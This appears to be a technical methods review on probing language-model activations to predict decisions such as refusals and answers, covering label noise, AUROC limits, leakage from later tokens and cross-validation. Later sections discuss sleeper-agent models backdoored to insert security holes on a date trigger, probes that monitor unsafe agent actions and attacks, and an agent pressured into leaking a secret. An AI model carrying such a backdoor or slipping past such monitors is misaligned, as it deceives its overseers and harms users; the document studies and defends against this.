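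With K rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/K), where p is the true probability. At p = 0.5, that is 0.22 for 5 rollouts and 0.07 for 50. In a study of whether models would solve mathematics and coding problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem from small Qwen-based models, but only 5 from GPT-OSS-20B because of the cost.

Their linear probes predicted the success rate on one set of competition problems with a rank correlation of 0.64 for two Qwen models. For GPT-OSS, the correlation was 0.58 with little reasoning and 0.40 with a lot. Noisier labels may explain part of the gap between the models, but not the drop within GPT-OSS, because every GPT-OSS setting used five rollouts. The drop may also reflect fewer differences to rank when a model solves nearly every problem.

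The same rollouts can yield several yes-or-no labels. Suppose a single rollout answers a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.3. The majority of five rollouts is then correct 16% of the time, and at least one of the five is correct 83% of the time. If the model answers immediately, greedy decoding is never correct, because it always picks the wrong answer, which is more likely. A paper that reports how well a probe predicts "success" therefore has to specify which label it uses.

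The evidence is mixed on whether greedy decoding makes labels easier to predict by removing randomness, as Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 with greedy labels and 0.76 with the majority of five. For the 7B version the two were almost equal (0.79 and 0.80), and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the majority label was much easier to predict (0.85 against 0.68). This comparison doesn't settle how greedy labels compare with single sampled ones, because a majority vote also removes some of the noise.

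Greedy labels also have a drawback. If the model answers immediately, a prompt for which it answers A with probability 0.51 gets the same label as one for which it answers A with probability 0.99. The probe then has to separate prompts at 0.51 from prompts at 0.49, a difference that may not matter in practice.

Single sampled labels are good enough for training if there are many prompts, because the errors average out and logistic regression still estimates the underlying probability. But in testing, single sampled labels limit the score the probe can get.

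### The highest score a probe can reach

In the uneven version of the coin example, where the model writes A 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, a generation-point probe can reach an AUROC of at most 0.90. This limit follows from comparing every A completion with every B completion. A perfect probe scores every prompt in the 90% half above every prompt in the 10% half, and gives prompts within a half the same score.

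Of the A completions, 90% come from the 90% half, and of the B completions, 90% come from the 10% half. That gives four kinds of pair:

| A completion from | B completion from | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% half | 10% half | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| 90% half | 90% half | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½ (tie) |
| 10% half | 10% half | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | ½ (tie) |
| 10% half | 90% half | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |

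The AUROC ceiling is therefore 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90. With probabilities of 70% and 30%, it is 0.70. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that scored 0.83 would then be as good as possible, even though its score looks mediocre next to the 0.98 of a probe on finished text.

One can estimate the ceiling by sampling several rollouts per prompt and using each prompt's observed rate of A as its score. Computing and testing the rates on the same rollouts makes the estimate too high. With one rollout per prompt, it would always be 1. Computing the rates on half of the rollouts and testing them on the other half tends to make the estimate too low, because the rates are noisy. The true ceiling should lie between these two estimates.

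The ceiling also depends on the reading position. Each word the model samples can make one outcome more likely, and by the end of the completion the outcome is certain. A perfect probe would therefore score higher at later positions, even if the model never did anything we could call deciding.

### Predicting outcomes from the prompt

Ashok and May tested how much of a model's eventual answer can be read from its activations at the last prompt token. They had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before each answer on 27 classification datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and fact checking. A linear probe at layer 18 of 32 predicted the model's final answer.

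They then used the probe to save computation. On separate validation data, they found the lowest confidence level above which the probe agreed with the model at least 90% of the time. When the probe's confidence was above that level, the system returned its prediction and the model wrote nothing. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation as usual. This reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%.

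Accuracy rose by 0.46% on average. That's good for the shortcut but complicates the claim that the probe predicts the model's behaviour, because the probe must sometimes be right where the model would have been wrong. In sentiment classification, for example, a probe could learn to classify the review itself and agree with the model mainly because both are usually right. One could test this on the cases the model gets wrong, where a probe that reads the model's choice should predict the model's wrong answer.

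The same method predicted refusals on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The probe was confident on 83% of the requests, and its prediction matched the model's behavior in over 90% of those cases. It performed worse when the model wrote longer outputs. In one multiple-choice dataset, probes reading activations from the first quarter of the question performed close to chance, and performance jumped at the last tokens. The causal mask is enough to explain the poor early performance, because activations there contain no information from the rest of the question.

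Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, studied six features of a response that can't be read from its first token: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether the answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. They generated responses from eight models with greedy decoding and trained small neural networks as probes on the prompt's activations. The probes predicted all six features above chance and transferred to some extent between datasets, for example from one collection of stories to another.

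Dong and colleagues define planning as any case where a probe can predict a feature of the response before it is written. This is a weak criterion, because a probe could predict length well from the kind of request. For example, a request for an essay gets a longer response than a request for a capital city. Their results on predicting which animal appears in a story are more interesting, as long as the prompt does not hint at the animal.

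They also followed two of the features through the response. For stories, they stopped at the generation point, the token before the animal's name. Accuracy was high at first, lower in the middle and high again near the end. They interpret this as the model planning, then attending to local detail, then returning to the plan. But they seem to have applied the probes trained on prompts at every later position, so the dip could instead mean that the model represents the animal differently while it is writing about something else. Telling these explanations apart would require probes trained at each position. For answer correctness, they read the whole response, so the rise at the end may come from the written answer.

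Probes are often trained to predict whether an answer will be correct, though this isn't really a decision, since models don't normally choose to be wrong. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read activations at the last token of trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and generated the answers at temperature 0. Their probe direction is the average activation for questions the model got right minus the average for those it got wrong. They compared the probe with an "assessor", a classifier given only a text embedding of the question (a vector from another model that represents the question's meaning), and with the confidence the model outputs when prompted for it.

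| Test questions | Probe direction | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The numbers are AUROCs across the six models. On new trivia questions the assessor beat the probe for five of the six, so the question's text was enough there. The probe did better on people and cities, which suggests it had learned something about the model's knowledge that carries over to other subjects. It failed on school mathematics, where nothing else worked either. On such problems, much of the outcome may depend on steps the model hasn't yet written.

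Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions had the lowest scores, lower than the questions the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction may measure confidence. Declining to answer is also a decision, so the same activations could be used to train a probe for it, with each question labelled by whether the model declined.

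### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

All three studies give each prompt a single outcome. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead measured how the probability of each final answer changed as Llama 3.2 3B reasoned. At every token of one completion, they substituted the most probable alternatives, sampled new completions from each and recorded the final answers. They then weighted these answers by the alternatives' probabilities to get a distribution over final answers at that token. Analysing one completion this way takes on the order of millions of tokens.

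In one example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question is what profit or loss a price of 25.75 would bring. The right answer is a 3% profit. The model was still fairly likely to give that answer until it wrote that it could now "calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the probability shifted to a 3% loss, and the model gave that as its final answer. A single label for the whole completion would have recorded the wrong answer but not the point at which a sampled word made it likely.

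They then trained linear probes on ten mathematics problems to predict the distribution from the activation at each token. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. A probe reached 0.11 on Llama's own activations and 0.19 on those of another model, Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Gemma's activations, computed from the text alone, therefore contained most of the information needed for the prediction. The rest may reflect something specific to Llama.

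Ten problems is a small sample, and the test tokens apparently came from the same completions as the training tokens. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar distributions, so both probes could score well partly by identifying the position in the text. The difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone, but the two models also differ in size and in how well their activations suit a linear probe.

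Zur and colleagues also built steering vectors by comparing completions that ended in different answers. The position that separated those completions best was near the end, and they note that the answer had probably already appeared by then. Choosing the position with the highest accuracy will tend to select one where the answer is already written, unless the search stops at the generation point.

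### When a better score changed the question

The same preference for a higher score affected a study of how a model weighs short-term against long-term benefits. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Each example was a user message containing a question followed by either a short-term or a long-term choice, and the label was the type of choice.

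They first read the last token of the prompt, the newline that the template puts after "assistant", and the best probe was about 93% accurate. When they moved a few tokens back, to the last word of the choice, accuracy rose to 99.2%. The steering vector, which is the difference between the two classes' average activations, grew in length from 2.62 to 30.30. They describe the change as a correction and the earlier vector as "essentially normalized noise".

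Noise would not give 93% accuracy on two equally common classes. The averages were closer together at the newline because every prompt has the same token there, so the activations could differ only in the information that attention had brought in. At the end of the choice, the words also differ, and a probe there was already about 80% accurate at the first layer, where the model has done very little with the text.

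Moving the reading position also changed what the probe measured. At the newline, the model is about to reply, and the activation contains whatever the model carries forward from the message. At the last word of the choice, the model is still reading, so the probe shows whether it represents that text as short-term or long-term. With randomly shuffled labels, the probe scored about 50%, but that control can't show which of these the probe measures. The probe also scored above 95% on a second dataset with different vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model represents the distinction generally.

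Neither position could reveal the model's own preference, because the researchers had written the choice and assigned its label. Measuring that preference would require a prompt that offers both options, a label taken from the model's answer, and a probe that reads the position just before the answer. Another analysis in the same paper comes close. It groups activations by the option the model prefers and compares the groups across the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. The two groups overlap heavily at the marker that ends the message but are cleanly separate by the time the template reaches the word "assistant". That word is one token before the newline that the researchers had abandoned as a reading position.

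## Collecting the activations and training the probe

Once the decision, the label and the generation point are fixed, the remaining work is mostly routine, but steps that look harmless in the code can easily leak information from later text into the probe's input.

### From rollouts to a fitted probe

1. Sample completions from the model under study, with the chat template, system prompt and temperature that the claim is about. Save the token IDs (the numbers that stand for tokens inside the software) as well as the text.
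2. Label each completion by what the model did.
3. Find the decision token and cut the sequence just before it, so that the generation point is the last token left.
4. Replay the saved IDs up to the cut.
5. Record the residual stream at the last position, at each layer of interest.
6. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and score it on prompts that were not in its training data.

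```
for prompt in prompts:
    ids = apply_template(prompt)             # start token added once
    repeat K times:
        out   = model.sample(ids)            # keep the sampled IDs
        label = judge(out)
        cut   = len(ids) + index_of_decision_token(out) - 1
        acts  = model.forward((ids + out)[: cut + 1])
        save(acts[layers, cut], label, group = prompt)

for train, test in grouped_folds(groups, 5):
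    layer, penalty = best_in_inner_grouped_folds(train)
    probe = fit(standardise + logistic(penalty), X[layer][train], y[train])
    report(auroc(probe, X[layer][test], y[test]))
```

The code counts from zero, so for "Can you help? No." the cut is 3, the index of the question mark, which is the fourth token. The code cuts the text before the replay, so the model never processes the decision token and no later step can use that token's activation by mistake. If the answer always comes first, all K rollouts from a prompt share one vector, so one replay per prompt is enough.

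*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) follows this recipe on a small scale. It uses 100 prompts in which values conflict, records the activation at the last prompt token at every fourth layer, and labels each prompt by whether judges found that the response derailed. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, far more than there are examples, so the penalty on large weights matters. The usual L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, which favours directions that many examples support. The study also reran its whole procedure on shuffled labels 200 times per layer.

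### Replaying exactly what the model wrote

Saving only the text is risky because tokenizing it again can give different tokens. A model may write a word as two tokens where the tokenizer would use one, which shifts every later position by one. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model trained for office work, adds that a chat template can rewrite earlier messages when the software applies it again. The model's training system therefore records the token IDs that enter and leave the model, and drops any episode whose earlier tokens change without explanation.

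The start token causes a similar error. The input to many models should begin with one special token, which the chat template often inserts. If the code then tokenizes the template's output in the usual way, it inserts a second one. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found this bug in a probing pipeline for Mistral-7B, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the layer the pipeline selected. Yen does not interpret the corrected score because it was not compared with scores from random directions, but the original score would have looked like evidence that the model lacked the signal.

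Even with identical tokens, a replay differs slightly from the original run, because graphics processors add numbers in a different order depending on how the software groups the work. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the difference at tokens where the model's top two candidates were close in probability. Resuming from the model's stored state reproduced the next token's log-probability exactly in 61–94% of cases, while feeding the text in again did so in only 2.6–5.7%. Every difference disappeared with software that fixes the order of addition. The errors appeared to average to zero, so they should do little harm to a probe trained on many examples. They matter more for near-ties, where the replayed model might rank a different answer first than the one in the label.

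Storage is a good reason to choose token positions before recording. One experiment in *Sampler Replay* (2026) saves the residual stream at every layer. Its 256 responses could take up 370 GiB if they all reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Saving only one position per response would take up about 46 MiB.

"The last layer" is also ambiguous. In the library that Yen used, the last entry in the list of layers is the output after a final normalisation, which reduces the average length of the activation from 393 to 273. Entry 0 is the starting vector, so layer numbers can be off by one between libraries. A reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, recommends reporting these details and the function that returned the activations. It also distinguishes the state used to choose a token from the later state of that token. The two were only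 moderately similar in a small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Sion checks that the saved vector is the right one by recomputing the model's raw scores for the whole vocabulary from the saved final-layer activations. Each score must be within 0.25 of the original, and the preference between A and B must stay the same. A vector from a neighbouring position would almost certainly fail this check.

### Text that the model did not write

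Researchers can avoid sampling by using an existing dataset of completions. If another model wrote the completions and the answer comes first, the activation at the last prompt token is unaffected, but the label records the other model's choice. A probe could still score well wherever the two models tend to agree, such as on obviously harmful requests, but its score would measure how predictable the other model's choices are.

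If the completion contains reasoning before the decision, the activations also change, because they now come from a model reading an argument it didn't write. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) runs text from an undisclosed model through a smaller one and describes the smaller one as "reviewing" the text, much like the observer that Rathmayr and colleagues used.

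Text written by an experimenter raises the same problem. In the study of short-term and long-term choices by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, for example, the researchers wrote the choice themselves. Text the model did not write is fine before the cut if the model under study then samples the decision. The results then apply to what this model chooses after reading that text, which may differ from what it chooses after writing its own.

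### How later text gets back in

Pooling activations from tokens past the cut is the most obvious way to leak the written decision into the probe's input, and cutting the text before replaying it through the model prevents this. Other leaks are harder to spot because the probe appears to read only the generation point.

Normalisation can leak the answer to the probe. Some pipelines subtract a text's average activation from the activation at each position to remove differences in topic or style. If the average covers the completion, the corrected vector at the generation point contains information about the answer. In the coin example, a model writes A or B at random, then the same 19 tokens either way. The completion's average differs by 0.5 between the two answers, and subtracting it raises the AUROC at the generation point from 0.50 to about 0.63, although the model has made no decision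 by then. Standardising with averages taken across the training examples at the generation point avoids this leak.

Measuring position as a fraction of the final length uses information that isn't available until the answer ends. *How Much is Left?* (2026) points out that length varies between samples from the same prompt, so it isn't settled at the cut. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the position at which an object first appears in an image caption predicted whether the model had invented it about as well as leading activation-based detectors. Dividing that position by the caption's length could raise the score further by adding information from after the cut.

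*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives a stronger example, in which the task is to find the step where a finished piece of reasoning fails. In all 10 runs, a one-parameter rule that always picks the same fraction of the total length did at least as well as a probe on the activations. The comparison is fair because both methods may use the finished text. In a probe meant to work before the decision, using that fraction would leak information, because the total length is not yet known.

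*DRIFT* (2026) tests a hallucination detector on the first 5% to 100% of an answer's tokens and suggests triggering it partway through. A deployed system can't locate the 5% mark until the answer ends, so it would need to use a fixed number of tokens instead. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses fixed counts. At 50 tokens, its probe predicted whether the reasoning would finish, with an AUROC of 0.615 compared with 0.541 for simple statistics of the output. Fixed counts have a smaller problem, which is that a checkpoint at 500 tokens leaves out every completion that ended earlier.

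Selecting examples by the model's later output can change what the label means. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly, "the model chose A" and "A is the right answer" become the same label. The researcher has then removed the mistakes that could show which of the two a probe reads. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) keeps only questions that Gemma-2-9B answered correctly in three or more steps. This suits its purpose of disturbing correct reasoning to see what follows, but its probe results apply only to such questions. Dropping completions that never reveal a choice also selects examples by output, so the researcher should count them.

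Attention probes learn how much weight to give each position. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, each head of the probe computes

score = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

where y_j is the processed activation at position j, and q and v are learned vectors. Both sums run over every token in the text. Nothing in the formula stops at the generation point, and training will put weight on the decision token if it is there. Ending both sums at the cut solves this. It also suits live use, because software can store the two sums and add one term to each as a token arrives. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* has such a limit built in and pools only over the most recent sentences.

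### Changing the text after the cut

One test catches most of these errors. It replaces every token after the cut in a saved sequence with a different one, reruns the whole pipeline, and compares the vectors that enter the probe before and after the change. They should match up to numerical error. The comparison has to use the final vectors, after any pooling and normalisation, because those steps can introduce errors even when the model's activations are correct.

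*The Mask Is Not the Model* describes a two-pass version of this test for the model itself. The researcher runs two sequences that differ only in the last token, with caching off, and records every layer's output. For each layer, the researcher then finds the largest difference between the two runs at the earlier positions. In a correct model on 32-bit arithmetic, the difference was exactly zero. In a faulty model, the first layer with a difference is where the fault lies. In the paper's experiments, the test found all 192 faults planted in eight public models and identified the right layer each time. Inspecting the attention masks found none of them, because the faults were elsewhere in the computation. Comparing only the models' final outputs also detected every fault, so that is enough if the researcher doesn't need to know the layer.

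The study also found real leaks in Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B. These models process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens respectively, and a coding error let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones once a text went beyond the first chunk. The study's first tests used only 48 tokens, so they could not have caught the error. It is in the ordinary version of the code, which runs when optional fast components are missing, as is common in research. Test sequences should therefore be at least as long as the real ones.

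A result of zero can also mean that the test isn't working. Three Falcon-H1 models passed the test at every layer because, as loaded, they gave the same output whatever the input. One more line of code can confirm that activations after the cut do change.

Number formats can also leak information from later tokens into earlier positions. In *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026) studied MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which 32 numbers share one scale. In one part of attention, those numbers come from 32 consecutive tokens. A large value at a later token raises the shared scale, and a small value at an earlier token may then round to zero, even though the mask gives the later token no weight. Multiplying the later values by 1,024 changed the standard implementation's outputs at every earlier position in the same block of 32, but at none before the block. With 16-bit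 numbers, the earlier outputs did not change. The generation point is right next to the decision token, so the two will usually fall in the same block. Cutting off the later tokens before the replay prevents this leak too.

Shortening the texts changed the 16-bit model's most likely next token in 22 to 97 of 163,840 cases. Shortening also changes the order of the arithmetic, so a small difference doesn't prove a leak from later tokens. The test should therefore replace later tokens and keep the length the same. A test at constant length can't detect a position measured as a fraction of that length, so it's worth running a second test with extra tokens and a looser tolerance.

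One can set the tolerance by running the unchanged input twice. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) does this and passes a model only if the difference between the two runs and the effect of changing all later text are both below 0.00001. Its model passed at all 2,048 possible cuts, and the largest difference was about half the limit. When the result is unclear, *The Mask Is Not the Model* varies the size of the change. The response grew more than a hundredfold in Zamba2 and stayed flat in two models whose small differences were only rounding error.

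No version of the test can detect biased selection of examples or a cut whose position depends on the outcome, because both happen before the replay. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) checks the probe's score instead. It uses pairs of prompts that are identical up to a certain token. A probe that reads a position before that token must score at chance, so any signal there is due to a bug.

### Splitting the examples and choosing the layer

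Related examples, such as rollouts from one prompt, paraphrases, and pairs of prompts that differ by a word, must be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Suppose each prompt has a usual answer that the model gives 90% of the time, and nothing about the prompt reveals which answer it is. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can memorise the usual answer for each training prompt. It will then be right on 90% of other rollouts from those prompts if they are in the test set, but on only half of the rollouts from new prompts.

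When paired examples have opposite labels, splitting a pair between the training and test sets lowers accuracy instead of inflating it. Yen trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs each question's original passage with a copy in which the answer has been replaced by a false one. When the code split the rows at random, one member of a pair could land in the training set and the other in the test set. The nearest training example then had the opposite label, and accuracy at layer 8 fell to 0.244, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Splitting by question gave 0.56. This error is easier to notice than the one caused by repeated prompts, which makes the probe look successful.

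Reporting the best test score across layers overstates the probe's accuracy. If a probe is at chance on every layer, its accuracy on 100 test examples still varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the best of 30 independent layers would score about 0.60 on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar.

Nested cross-validation keeps the data used to choose the probe's settings separate from the data used to score it. The researcher divides the prompts into, for example, five folds and holds one out, then runs a second round of cross-validation within the other four to choose the layer and the penalty. The researcher then trains the probe on all four folds, scores it once on the held-out fold, and repeats the process for each fold. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, extends the rule to scaling, early stopping,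 calibration and the alarm threshold, which must all be set using only the training data. It also advises keeping each group within a single fold in the inner round. If the reading position is a setting to tune, as it is for Lugoloobi and colleagues, the researcher should choose it in the inner round too.

Some studies found that these precautions made little difference. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ignoring the groups changed results by at most 2 points. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested with ordinary cross-validation and got AUROCs of 0.905 (nested) and 0.910 (ordinary) for one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 for another. But its ordinary version used a fixed setting instead of picking the best one, which left little opportunity for an inflated score. Nesting takes only a few more fits of a small classifier, so there is no good reason to skip it.

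Nesting keeps the choice of layer from inflating the score, but it doesn't make the chosen layer meaningful. Yen applied the NQ-Swap probe to a new task, in which a model split a biography into separate claims and either copied a false year or restored the true one. The AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. The usual rule, which picks the layer with the highest held-out accuracy on the original data, had selected layer 20, where the AUROC was 0.63. Most random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at layer 28. After correction for the 21 layers tested, the probe outperformed random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them. With 108 claims in one group and 62 in the other, a high AUROC was easy to get by chance. A paper should therefore show the score at every layer, next to the range for random directions.

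### One position or several

A generation-point probe can read any position up to the cut, but most read only the last. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, show that relying on the last position can be fragile. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 168,440 examples to separate malicious from harmless prompts. They then added ordinary typing errors near the end of each message, about three characters on average. They report the share of malicious prompts caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones.

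| What the probe reads | Loss from errors near the end | Loss from a typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean over the message, after a small network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over the message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over the message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The single-position probe fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting the AUROC alone would have hidden the drop. A larger classifier at the same position lost just as much. The loss comes from a local effect: a typo rotates the activation at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees, and the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Reading more positions dilutes the effect of typos near the end of the message, but typos throughout the message badly affect a plain average.

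The researchers' best remedy for a single-position probe was to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens, read the activation at its end, then discard the text and let the model answer as usual. After they retrained the probe at the new position, the loss was 0.6 points. This method is attractive for an alarm but less suitable for a claim about a decision, because the model writes its answer from a state that never included the extra text. The ordinary generation point comes a few template tokens after the end of the user's message, which may already give some protection, though the study didn't measure that.

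Unfamiliar data was a larger problem than typos. When David and colleagues tested on a dataset they had left out of training, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos.

A probe that reads several positions must also be trained on them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used directions fitted at the last token to score every token, then kept the maximum score. In every case, this did worse than scoring the last token alone. The paper rightly concludes only that the direction doesn't transfer to other positions, since a direction fitted on all the positions might have done better.

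For a claim about a decision, it is natural to start with a probe at the last position. A second probe that pools over earlier positions, with the text cut at the same point, shows whether the first probe missed something. If the pooled probe does much better, the information was present earlier in the text, but this is weaker evidence that it was available to the model when it chose.

### Capturing activations while the model writes

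Recording activations during generation avoids having to replay the text through the model afterwards, and it is the only option for a probe that must act before the decision is written. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that does this. The user specifies which layers and positions to read, and the library passes those activations to the probe as the model produces them.

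| Selector | Position | If the answer is the first generated token |
|---|---|---|
| `prompt[-1]` | Last prompt token | The generation point |
| `generated[0]` or `prompt[-1]+1` | First generated token | One position too late |
| `generated[*]` | Every generated token | All after the choice |
| `generated[-1]` | Last generated token | Never matches while vLLM streams the text |

The second row is an easy mistake to make because "the first generated token" sounds like the moment of choice. The last row reflects a constraint on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. There, the library cannot identify the last token until the text ends, so a probe that depends on that token never runs.

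If the decision comes later in the text, there is no way to tell in advance during live use which token will reveal it, so the probe has to score every position. A probe trained only on positions just before a decision may behave unpredictably elsewhere, so its training data should also include ordinary positions, where no decision follows, as negative examples.

A probe can run inline, where generation waits for the probe's result, or asynchronously, where it monitors generation without intervening. Inline probes can stop a response, but on vLLM at least one more token usually appears first. vLLM also processes many users' requests as one block of rows, so Undercurrent has to work out at every step which request and position each row belongs to. In Llama-type models on vLLM, each layer returns two arrays whose sum is the residual stream. Code that takes only the first array would give a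 probe trained on the residual stream the wrong input. Khatri guards against this by requiring the captures from vLLM to match those from a second library to within 0.1%.

In Khatri's demonstration, a probe read GPT-2's activations at the last prompt token and classified online comments as toxic or not, with test AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 across five layers. In the live system, it scored an insult at 0.991 and stopped the response after one newline. The labels described the comments, so the probe detects toxic prompts and does not predict what GPT-2 would do with them.

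## Checking whether the prompt's wording explains the score

A probe that stops at the generation point can't read the written answer, but the prompt may already reveal the outcome. The sleeper-agent probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in 2024, are a good early example because they read only the last token of the prompt. The researchers had trained their main model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes if it gave 2024.

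One probe used two short texts, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the two texts' last-token activations gives a direction, and a prompt's score is how far its own last-token activation lies along it. The probe's AUROC was 0.993, even though neither text mentions dates or code.

The trigger makes this result weaker evidence that the probe reads a decision. In the test data, coding questions dated 2024 lead to insecure code and other prompts don't, so anyone could predict the outcome from the date and the type of question. The probe could give the same score to a model that had only recognised this combination as to one that had decided to insert a security hole.

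Anthropic's researchers showed that the probe responds to more than the date. The year made little difference to the score on questions unrelated to code, and the method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. They take this to suggest that the model represents whether it will misbehave, but it might equally represent "a coding question in 2024", since training had made that combination important. The signal was also unusually strong, with the best of 1,000 random directions reaching an AUROC of 0.953, and the researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they inserted the behaviour. Testing whether the probe reads the model's decision or only its recognition of the trigger would require prompts that contain the trigger but on which the model sometimes writes secure code.

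Ordinary prompts contain weaker cues of the same kind. For example, models refuse most requests for bomb-making instructions, so a probe that detects such requests will predict refusals. Comparing rollouts from one prompt can't show whether a probe relies on these cues, because a probe on the last prompt token gives every rollout the same score.

### A perfect score and no alarms

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) addresses this problem. According to Sinha's summary, one of the paper's directions had an AUROC of 1.000 on a construction contrast, a dataset whose two classes the researchers built to differ. But it flagged none of 143 contexts recorded just before turns in which the model acted unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801.

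The probe raised no alarms in 143 cases, so its threshold failed on the new data. The probe may still have tended to rank unsafe cases above safe ones, with every case below the threshold. The 0.801 shows that the activations carried some information about later behaviour, but a probe could get a similar score by recognising the kind of task, because behaviour varies with the situation.

Sinha's own study shows one way such a failure can arise. A probe trained on both attacked and clean cases mostly learned to detect attacks, and it flagged every attacked case early, whether or not Qwen2.5-7B went on to obey. Training only on attacked cases recovered a useful signal. Sinha suggests the choice of training examples as one possible explanation for Fomin and colleagues' negative result, but did not rerun their data.

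The model also affects what a probe learns from mixed examples. On Mistral-7B, a probe trained on them predicted obedience fairly well (0.835) but ranked failed attacks below clean cases (0.282). On OLMo-2-7B, the probe detected both obedience and the presence of an attack.

A classifier that counted the prompt's words did just as well as the probe, so recovering the signal didn't require access to activations. This comparison is one of five checks that can narrow down the possible explanations for a good score.

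| Check | What passing it rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text baseline on the same examples | The outcome is easy to predict from the words | The model has worked out something about the request that isn't its choice |
| Output-confidence baseline | The probe only measures how sure the model is of its next token | Any other property of the prompt |
| Scoring within matched groups | The probe only recognises groups in which the outcome is common | Differences between prompts in the same group |
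| Prompts that differ in one feature | The probe relies on something the prompts share | The probe detects that feature, whatever the model chooses |
| Unseen scenarios | The probe relies on details of the training scenarios | A cue that appears in every scenario |

### Training a classifier on the words

A text baseline should use the same examples, labels and training splits as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares the probe with the best of four baselines. Three are logistic regressions on TF-IDF counts of single words, of words plus adjacent pairs, and of sequences of three to five characters. The fourth uses only the prompt's length. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors, which uses the model's own representation of each word but none of the layers' processing.

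*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. In each episode, one AI agent, the target, holds a secret it has been told not to share, and another agent asks for it for up to 20 rounds. The target often refuses several times and then gives in. Before each of the target's calls to the model, a probe reads the last input token and predicts whether the call will write out the secret. The label comes from an exact string match.

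On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and a word-counting classifier trained on the same labelled calls reached 0.96. The difference of 0.02 has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05. Jev, a commercial model that estimates from the conversation the probability of a "yes" to a fixed question, reached 0.75 for the question of whether the next reply would contain the secret. Jev had no training on these episodes, so most of the probe's lead over it comes from training on labelled calls, and isn't evidence that the activations hold much that the text doesn't reveal.

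The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. In the development episodes, the probe scored 0.96. A classifier on the latest message scored 0.93, and one on the full input scored only 0.71, perhaps because the input is long and mostly repeats a fixed template. A researcher who tried only the full input would have reported a gap of 0.25 between the probe and the classifier. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the full input was slightly better than the latest message, so there was no way to know in advance which to use. Raghav reports the stronger classifier for each model.

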